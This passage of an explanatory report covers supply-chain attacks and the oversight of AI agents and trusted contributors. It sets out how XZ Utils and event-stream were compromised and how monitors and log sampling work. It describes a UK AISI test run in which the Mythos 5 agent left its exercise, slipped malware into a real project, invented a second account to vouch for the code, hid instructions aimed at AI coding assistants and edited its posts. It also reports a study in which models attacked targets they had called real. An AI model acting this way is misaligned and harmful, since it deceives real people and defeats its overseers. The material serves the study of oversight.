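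The removal went faster than Saunders's estimate suggested. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that also ran in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, adds that the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was in so many systems. The removal took a little over seven months, measured from Trump's order to the BBC's report.

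Seven months is probably near the fast end for replacing a system relied on this heavily. The president had ordered the change, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, and Hegseth's order required it to keep providing the service in the meantime. Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked, so the Pentagon may have shortened the certification that Saunders had in mind. A hospital whose vendor had just gone bankrupt would have none of these advantages.

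The substitutes took time to arrive. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was expected to launch on the military's platform for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it launched on 31 August, after months of security testing.

What the military lost is much less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. In September, an unnamed official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Part of that gap arose because the unclassified platform didn't let the official build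 agents. These accounts are anecdotes, without measurements from before and after the switch.

The case may also understate how hard it would be to remove a true agent. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot, in a few tightly controlled places with no connection to weapons. The developers in Reuters's report had clearly gone further. Still, the hospital's agent, which places orders and holds the only current records, does more on its own than Claude did in most of the uses Kahn describes.

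### The two court rulings

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it under both. It won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. The Pentagon had justified its decision in a four-page memo, warning that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. The judge found nothing in the record to support this. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a copy of Claude that is running on military systems, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before the military uses it. By then, the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.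 The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found no sign of sabotage by an adversary, which is what the law the Pentagon used is meant to prevent.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever their motive, and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the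 possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower law, so the two rulings can stand together. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree.

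Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude through the training of each new version, and that the military can't use models "trapped in amber". Both points seem right. A supplier may have no control over the copy a customer is running, but a customer that needs the next version has to accept whatever the supplier trained into it. It therefore helps an overseer to know how long an organisation could stay on its current version, as well as how long it could manage without the system.

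### Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese models

The Pentagon's contractor overestimated the time needed, but early estimates for removing Chinese telecommunications equipment from US networks were much too low. Small rural carriers had bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked well. US officials came to fear that China's government could use it for spying or sabotage, and in 2020 Congress set up a programme to pay for replacing it.

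That September, carriers told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress granted $1.9 billion. When carriers applied for the money in early 2022, they asked for $5.6 billion. The FCC cut this to $4.98 billion, which was still $3.08 billion more than Congress had granted. It could offer the smaller carriers, which had first claim, only about 40% of their approved costs. The bill more than doubled between the first estimate and the applications, though the comparison is imperfect because the two groups of carriers were not identical.

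Each carrier had a year from its first payment to finish, but the FCC granted one six-month extension after another as carriers ran short of money, parts and crews. Congress did not cover the funding shortfall until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the rest from the Treasury. Many carriers had still not finished by then. Britain, which had spent years inspecting Huawei's products, gave its carriers until the end of 2027 to remove them from 5G networks.

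In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees raised a similar worry about AI in a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairmen's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen warn that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

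The comparison with Huawei works only in part, because replacing a model doesn't require crews to swap out physical equipment, and a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer disappears. The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing the customised versions and the workflows around them would take most of the time. If the Pentagon needed seven months for one supplier, the forecast of "years" for thousands of companies is believable, but it comes from people arguing for restrictions and nobody has tested it.

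### How a removal test can mislead

A rehearsed switch may go smoothly because the substitute runs on the same model as the original, like suppliers A and B in the earlier example. The rehearsal then doesn't show what would happen if that model failed. The Pentagon may have a similar shared dependence on Maven. It now has several models where it had one, which Michael calls the main lesson of the affair. But *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the military AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. Maven itself has therefore probably become harder to remove, even though the model inside it is now easier to swap.

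Staff may also have lost the skill that the plan relies on. The officials who went back to Excel could do so because they still knew how. Some evidence from medicine suggests that such skills fade. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres adopted it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. A rehearsal in the first year, while staff still remember the old method, could go much better than the same rehearsal in the fifth.

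Switching to another AI can cause a similar problem. Kahn points out that people who have used one model for months know where it often goes wrong. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. In a short rehearsal, testers would notice the slower work but could easily overlook those errors.

The most common failure may be that the test never happens. The better the tool, the more a day without it disrupts work, and the more reasonable it sounds to postpone the test until after a busy period. The Pentagon's users stalled even under a direct order from the president. Their reluctance isn't a sign of a hidden aim, but it means an overseer can't leave the timing of the test to the people who like the tool most.

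Finally, even a completed removal may leave the system's work in place. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. The Pentagon can switch Claude off, but the code that people wrote with it keeps running until someone replaces it. If an overseer worries about what the system may have put into that code, someone has to examine the code even after the system is gone.

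## Checking contributions from trusted helpers

Checking a helper's work as it arrives is easier than reviewing years of it after the helper has gone. The best public record of attempts to do this comes from open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and offer to improve. A typical project has one or two maintainers, often unpaid, who decide which outside changes to accept. If a contributor's changes are consistently good, the maintainers may let them change the code without asking (known as commit access) and later publish new versions. A stranger who helps one tired maintainer can therefore gain the ability to change software that runs on a great many computers.

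### How Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with a few helpers between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, when Jia Tan appeared. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes what followed. Jia Tan sent the project a small settings file for text editors on 29 October 2021 and a fix for a build problem a month later. More patches followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect.

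The pressure began in April 2022, when someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar wrote in June that the project would make no progress until it had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

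The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fake. Apparently nobody checked at the time, and checking would have been odd, because maintainers of free software routinely deal with impatient users.

Jia Tan's access then grew in small steps. GitHub, in the table below, is the website where many open-source projects keep their code.

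| Date | New access for Jia Tan |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation, which carried no special rights |
| November 2022 | Bug reports, which now went to both maintainers |
| December 2022 | Changing the code directly |
| March 2023 | Publishing releases; receiving reports from Google's automated bug-finding service |
| January 2024 | The project's web page |
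| March 2024 | A proposed role as co-maintainer of the compression code in Linux's core |

On its own, each of these steps would look like a maintainer sharing his chores. A dated inventory like the hospital's would have shown that, from March 2023, one person could change the code, publish it and receive many of the reports of problems with it.

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. On several widely used versions of Linux, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. The lobbying then resumed, with Jia Tan writing to a developer at Fedora, a version of Linux, to ask him to adopt the new release. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who had sent the project two patches in 2023 and had no other presence online, asked Debian to do the same, and more unknown accounts supported him. On 28 March,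 Jia Tan made a similar request to Ubuntu.

### How Andres Freund found the backdoor

That same day, Andres Freund privately told Debian's security team what he had found. Freund, who worked on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, had been noticing odd things for some weeks on machines running a development version of Debian. Remote logins used too much processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. In his public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a login attempt that used to fail after 0.3 seconds now took 0.8.

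Freund traced the extra half second to XZ's compression library. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the problem came from the XZ project itself, whose released files contained a line missing from its public code. He also considered whether an intruder had taken over the maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the maintainer had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Freund described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

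Engineers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, had also seen symptoms. They started getting Valgrind errors on 4 March. Jia Tan published a "fix" on 8 March as a distraction, and the next day replaced the backdoor files with versions that no longer caused the errors. Jia Tan was handling complaints about a problem Jia Tan had caused, and answered them well enough that the engineers' inquiry did not expose the backdoor.

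Freund found the backdoor 33 days after its release. By then it had reached Debian's development versions and a beta of Fedora 40, but hardly any finished systems. On 29 February, a developer had already proposed that systemd, which manages background services on most Linux machines, stop loading XZ's library, as part of a routine effort to trim what systemd depended on. The project accepted the proposal on 5 March. Cox believes that the change would have defeated the attack, because the backdoor reached the login program through systemd. The developer apparently didn't know about the backdoor, so removing access that a program doesn't need can stop an attack even when nobody has noticed it.

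### The event-stream handover

An earlier attacker gained control in weeks instead of years. Event-stream was a small JavaScript package for handling streams of data, and 3,931 other packages used it, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). Its author, Dominic Tarr, had 422 packages and had done little work on this one for two years. In 2018, a GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them full rights to publish event-stream on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

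Many programmers were angry that Tarr had handed a popular package to a stranger, right9ctrl. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) answered that a maintainer gets "literally nothing" from a popular package once it stops being fun. He added that he had shared publishing rights before, as had many others in the community, and that right9ctrl had seemed to be trying to help.

For a few days, right9ctrl did helpful work on event-stream, updating a dependency, adding examples and publishing a release in early September. On 9 September, the account made event-stream depend on flatmap-stream, a new package that another unfamiliar account had published in August. Flatmap-stream was still harmless, and a week later right9ctrl removed it from the newest version of event-stream. On 5 October, a new release of flatmap-stream added malicious code, which anyone who installed the September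 version of event-stream then downloaded automatically. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code targeted Copay, a bitcoin wallet app, and was designed to steal from accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. It had no effect anywhere else, so most developers who installed it saw no sign of it.

The attack came to light because an outdated encryption function triggered a warning. On 29 October, a developer named Jayden Seric asked the makers of another tool, nodemon, about the warning. On 20 November, a user called FallingSnow identified the likely attack and raised it publicly. npm says its security team heard about it on the morning of 26 November and removed the package. The malicious version had been available for 52 days. Snyk puts the number of downloads at 8 million and thinks that without the warning, the attack would probably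 have gone unnoticed for a long time.

Tarr could not withdraw the bad release himself because he no longer had publishing rights. The project had come to depend on its new helper even to withdraw a release that the helper had made.

### Kai Gritun and "reputation farming"

Jia Tan took 14 months to get from a first patch to commit access. In February 2026, an AI agent got through the early part of this process much faster. Its GitHub account, under the name Kai Gritun, was created on 1 February. By the middle of the month, it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects, and 22 of those projects had accepted changes, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The projects included several important development tools, one of them from the internet company Cloudflare.

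The profile didn't disclose that Kai Gritun was an AI agent. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, learned this only because the agent emailed him to offer its services. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned changes that another project had accepted, and proposed starting with small tasks to prove its quality.

The accepted work was harmless, and human reviewers had approved it. Lawson's employer, the security firm Socket, nevertheless interprets the activity as "reputation farming", meaning the account was contributing in order to look trustworthy. The practice is older than AI agents. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, reported that people were inflating their standing on GitHub by adding activity to closed discussions.

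Socket's main evidence about motive is that Kai Gritun advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. That fits an ordinary commercial motive at least as well as a malicious one, since freelancers have long used open-source work to attract clients. Socket acknowledges it doesn't know whether Kai Gritun had malicious instructions and argues that the incentive matters more.

Socket suggests that an agent could now build a reputation like Jia Tan's in far less time, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The agent Kai Gritun got roughly one change into each of 22 projects, and CSO Online reports no project giving it commit access. Jia Tan worked with one maintainer for more than two years, until the maintainer relied on the help. Kai Gritun's case does show that an agent can now build a long list of accepted contributions within days, and maintainers might take such a list as a sign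 of a serious developer.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an agent submitted a useful fix with something hidden in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack two versions of a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

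The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional network and, by coincidence, found two real developers and a public project with no connection to the test. One of the developers also had an email address at a domain the agent had encountered in its test environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the exercise would install the project's next release, so it tried to get malicious code into that release.

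The project was myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. Using the name miraholt31, the agent opened a pull request that fixed a crash and hid code to download and run further software. Meanwhile, it sent emails and five file transfers under invented identities. Two of the transfers contained malicious code, and the agent used others to urge the maintainer to accept the fix. It also hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report on another of the maintainer's projects. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), includes a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the pull request had already been approved.

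Sinan Can Demir, an outsider studying computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request while looking for projects to improve his portfolio, and warned publicly that it contained malware. As Reuters (2026) reports, miraholt31 insisted that the change was harmless. A second account, supposedly belonging to Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, then posted that the update was clean. The same agent controlled both accounts. Its summarised reasoning included a plan to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would look like independent feedback. The agent also edited its earlier posts and passed off the malicious code as something left over from private testing.

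Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. The test and Claude's assessment both supported his suspicion. Accounts differ on whether he ran the code before or after his first warning. The test briefly gave the agent control inside the isolated environment, but the agent didn't escape or obtain any passwords. The maintainer then rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

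AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes and shut down all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 212,840 messages. Demir and the maintainer had protected the project without knowing about the test, and nobody at AISI had heard of Demir when its alert led staff to stop the agent.

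The review also showed that agents in separate runs had found one another's GitHub accounts, shared login credentials and left each other instructions. Code from one run executed in at least 53 containers that GitHub uses for automatic updates, though Gooding reports that AISI found no sign that it had spread further. When GitHub suspended the account involved, the agent appealed while posing as a human. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, and in August it began scanning about 40,000 older test samples for similar behaviour, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

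AISI's own choices explain part of what happened. It left internet access on, left the developers' hacking filters off, and didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone. In the two most serious runs, a faulty prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network, so the exercise seemed impossible to complete as designed. Willison considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions. But the faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

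Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise, and no published account suggests that it wanted a lasting role in the project. In that respect, it resembles the hospital agent that used a manager's password to place an order. But much like whoever was behind Jia Tan, it combined a useful contribution with an invented supporter and pressure on a volunteer, and it did so in less than two days.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

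AISI could not say at first whether Mythos 5 had recognised that it was dealing with real people. At some points in its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They took the summary of earlier work that the model would have continued from and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

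With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. They point out that an operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, so this isn't quite a case of an agent defying its user.

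Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked after similar evidence had led them to say, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it, which would make the result less reassuring.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited an instruction file for Claude in the project's code, although any human developer who uses Claude might have one. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. The phrase comes from human psychology and may suggest more than the experiments can show. The researchers also suggest a plainer possibility,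 that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Either way, a reviewer can't rely on what an agent says about its own work. The result might also help explain why Claude was useful to Demir, who put a direct question to a separate copy that had no exercise to finish. That is only a guess, and a separate copy wouldn't be much help if someone had tampered with the underlying model, since it could have the same flaw.

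AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident in October. AISI has also been sharing the transcripts with the evaluation group METR, whose independent review does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### Judging the change, running it and checking who vouches for it

Demir judged the pull request by what its code would do, not by the contributor's manner or the useful bug fix. This is the most direct check, but it works only if someone can read the change and the harmful part is already there. Much of the XZ backdoor was in test files that nobody could read as ordinary code. Flatmap-stream was harmless when event-stream began using it, so a reviewer would have had to look again after the October update to find the problem.

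Reviewers also have to keep checking people they trust. Jia Tan's first patches needed Collin's approval, but Jia Tan could later add the harmful files directly. The hospital clerk similarly checked the agent's timetable most carefully when the agent had the least access. Many companies require a second person to approve every change, however senior its author. In a project with two maintainers, one of whom is the attacker, that rule leaves one exhausted volunteer to approve the attacker's changes. Collin might still have missed the harmful changes. In 2023, he personally reworked a patch from Hans Jansen that looked like a speed improvement and later turned out to help the backdoor.

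Running a change in isolation can settle an argument about what it does, as it did for Demir, and it limits the damage if the suspicion is right. Misbehavior in isolation is good evidence against the code, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because the test may not have recreated the conditions that trigger the problem. Freund's slow logins did not appear when he first started the login program by hand, and the event-stream attack needed Copay's particular setup.

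Checking that endorsers are independent would have helped in both the XZ and myNetwork cases. In the public discussion of the myNetwork change, two accounts vouched for the code and one warned against it, but the same agent was behind both accounts that vouched for it. An endorsement is useful if the maintainer knows the endorser some other way, or if the endorser shows work that others can repeat. Without either, endorsements from five strangers add little to an endorsement from one. Gooding observes that an agent can now generate both the contributor's history and the community feedback that maintainers use to judge a change.

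Inside an organisation, the endorser may be another AI system. If the hospital had a second agent approve the first one's orders, and both ran on the same model, an auditor would learn very little from their agreement.

### What careful review costs volunteers

These checks take time, and the people doing them are often unpaid. Assuming a careful review takes half an hour, Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests required more than 51 hours of other people's work in about two weeks. A simple fix might take only a few minutes to review, but reviewers can't find another 51 hours each time the agent submits another hundred requests.

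Jeff Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, has seen a growing number of poor pull requests written with AI. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, he writes that the wider problem became so bad that GitHub added an option to turn off pull requests entirely. This saves maintainers time, but it also shuts out honest contributors, who may be the only people willing to take over some of the work.

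Large companies have better options. The software company Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, including those from its own staff, and uses AI to help detect malicious ones. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe how the company discovered attempted attacks by hackerbot-claw, an AI agent designed to target software projects' automated workflows. A volunteer can use an AI model for a first check, as Demir did, but somebody still has to pay for it and deal with the false alarms.

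Tarr proposed that users either pay the maintainers of the packages they depend on or, as he preferred, help maintain them. Either would have given Collin an alternative to relying on the one person who kept offering to help.

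## Keeping logs and following up small anomalies

A maintainer who reads a pull request can stop harmful code before it runs. Once the code or the agent is running, an overseer depends on the log and on someone investigating small anomalies. Andres Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor after looking into a half-second delay. In three larger intrusions, the first clues were, respectively, a second phone on an employee's account, a batch of undelivered text messages, and an alert that had been wrong before.

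### SolarWinds and the second phone

FireEye, a US security company, required employees logging in remotely to confirm their identity on a registered phone. In late 2020, its security staff saw that one employee's account had two phones registered and asked him about the second. He hadn't registered it. Kevin Mandia, the chief executive, later said this made the company declare a full-blown incident. Apart from the extra phone, the intruder logged in just as the staff did.

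On 8 December, FireEye announced that someone had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Mandia told a Senate committee in February 2021 that the earliest trace of the intrusion led to a server running Orion, a network-monitoring product from the Texas company SolarWinds. With no other leads left, his staff took the software apart and found a backdoor inside an update that SolarWinds itself had signed and sent to customers. FireEye published the finding on 13 December.

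The intruders were inside SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's 2022 report on the federal response, which cites the company's chief executive. The US government blames Russia's foreign intelligence service. Infected Orion updates went out from March 2020, so the backdoor was in use for more than eight months before anyone exposed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The intruders went further into only some of their networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House. Orion monitored other machines, so customers had given it wide access and expected it to communicate with everything on their networks.

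Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic much earlier, in May 2020, coming from a server with a trial copy of Orion. The department asked for help from Mandiant, which was then part of FireEye, and from SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw in their code. Although the department had an anomaly, a log and expert help, the inquiry petered out before finding the cause, and the department went on to buy the product. FireEye had a stronger reason to keep investigating in its own investigation, since it already knew that it had been robbed.

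### Failed text messages in Athens

The wiretapping at Vodafone Greece began just before the 2004 Olympics. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders installed hidden software on three of the company's telephone exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, and on a fourth in October. The software misused a wiretapping function meant for the police. It copied calls from about 100 phones to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the defence and foreign ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy.

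On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped text messages from another phone company from arriving. An exchange automatically reported the failure. The fault looked unusual but fairly harmless, and Vodafone asked Ericsson, the manufacturer of the exchanges, to find the cause. Ericsson's investigators went through the copies that each exchange regularly made of its own programs and data. They found a list of the tapped numbers, and then the hidden programs. On 4 March, seven months after the first installation, Ericsson warned Vodafone.

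Nobody has established who did it, largely because evidence was lost. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, because the logs shared disk space with billing data, which Vodafone thought more important. In July 2005, during the investigation, the company upgraded two of the three servers staff used to access the exchanges. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, though its own policy required them. It later destroyed the visitor books for the period when the texts failed, because the six-month retention period had ended. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the failure had been issued a visitor's badge.

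Vodafone also moved too quickly to remove the software. Its technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the chief executive ordered its removal the next day. Prevelakis and Spinellis think this almost certainly alerted the intruders before the police could locate the listening phones. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, so the intruders may have known already. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

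### The State Department's custom alert

In June 2023, the US State Department caught an intrusion that Microsoft, which ran its email, had missed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, gives the fullest account in its 2024 report. The department's security staff had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search a log of who had opened which messages. After they noticed anomalies on 15 June, the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff investigated anyway, and on 16 June they called Microsoft.

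Microsoft spent about ten days working out what had happened. A group that the board links to China had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, which let it forge the digital passes that admit users to their mailboxes. The group had been reading mail since mid-May and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

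The department could write its rule only because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Customers with cheaper licences did not get the log of opened messages, so they could not have run the same check. In July 2023, after pressure from the US government, Microsoft agreed to give more customers that log at no extra charge. The board recommended that cloud companies make such records standard.

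### What to record and who should hold it

An organisation that logs only changes will miss an intruder who just reads files. The intruders in the State Department's mailboxes didn't need to alter anything, so a record of edits and deletions would have been no use. If the hospital logged only its agent's orders and timetable changes, the agent could open the salary files through the clerk's old payroll access and the log wouldn't record it. The hospital would need to log which files the agent opens as well, and to log the agent under its own name, not the clerk's.

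Some records are useful only when compared with another record. Ericsson's system could keep one list of the wiretaps the police had requested and another of the taps actually running, so that a tap the police hadn't requested would stand out. Vodafone got the tapping function in a 2003 upgrade but hadn't bought the optional system that kept the list of requests, so it couldn't compare the two. The comparison might have failed anyway, because the intruders' software kept the numbers it tapped off the official list of taps.

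It also matters who can change or withhold the log. In Athens, the log was on machines that the intruders controlled, and the intruders' software could switch it off. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest collecting records on a separate computer with its own software. The same reasoning applies to agents. The one that attacked the myNetwork project edited its earlier posts, and an agent that can write to its own log could edit that too.

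A different problem arises when a supplier controls the evidence of its own failures. Microsoft was both the company whose security had failed and the company that decided which customers could see the evidence. The hospital's vendor may hold the only full log of what the scheduling agent did, so an auditor who suspects the vendor would have to ask it for the evidence. Outside reviewers of AI developers often depend on the developer in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues saw no transcripts, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing.

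### How long to keep it

A log has to reach back to the start of the trouble, and that usually turns out to be further than anyone planned for.

| Intrusion | From first harmful use or release to discovery | From first known preparation to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | About a month | Unknown; Microsoft can't say when it lost the key |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | Over two years, from Jia Tan's first patch |
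| event-stream | About six and a half weeks | About 11 weeks, from the September handover |
| Vodafone Greece | Seven months | Nine months, from the first listening phones |
| SolarWinds | Over eight months | Nearly two years, from the first break-in |

Finding out who did it and how depends on the second interval. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked through a file saved after a system crash, but acknowledged that it had no logs to show this because of its retention policies. In March 2024, it said it hadn't found such a file containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the intruders got the key. The Government Accountability Office reported that after SolarWinds, investigators could collect only limited evidence because some agencies had preserved much less data than others.

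The only record from Vodafone's exchanges that went back far enough was the regular copies of their programs and data. These were made for repairs, and nobody had thought of them as evidence. Investigators used older copies to establish when the tapping had been active and to list who had called whom and for how long.

Long retention has drawbacks besides using disk space, because a log of everything an agent reads is also a copy of everything sensitive it has read. Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of customers' data for its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's document of the same name. Anthropic argues that a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. It says it caught several attacks through stolen accounts only by looking across many requests. Some customers chose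 Anthropic on the understanding that it would retain nothing, and the blogger expects highly regulated ones to leave.

Thirty days is shorter than any known interval in the table. It should still help against an intruder who is active now, but it would probably not show how an agent got its access a year ago.

### Reading everything or a sample

No one can read all of it. Suppose the hospital logs everything and a reviewer reads one in ten of the agent's actions, picked at random. If the agent uses the manager's password once, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. If it uses the password 20 times, the chance that her sample includes at least one use is

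1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

She also has to realise what she is looking at. If she would recognise only three in ten of the uses she reads, her chance of catching the agent on any one use is 3%, and over 20 uses it is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

So a sample will often reveal a habit but will probably miss a single serious act. The usual compromise is to have software scan far more than people can, looking for a few crude signs, and have people read what it flags. The AI Security Institute's alert about data leaving through Tor came from an automatic check of this kind. The software will miss anything it wasn't set up to look for, and each false alarm takes up someone's time.

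Anthropic has a version of this arrangement for its own staff's use of Claude. Other models read a share of the traffic, more in some places than in others. A filter then removes likely false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. A METR employee spent three weeks early in 2026 trying to get past the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

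Flagging anomalies helps little if the people who receive the flags dismiss them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case. The company's automated checks had flagged faulty training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The State Department's staff could understandably have dismissed their flags too.

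### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three of the four break-ins it later assessed. The three involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

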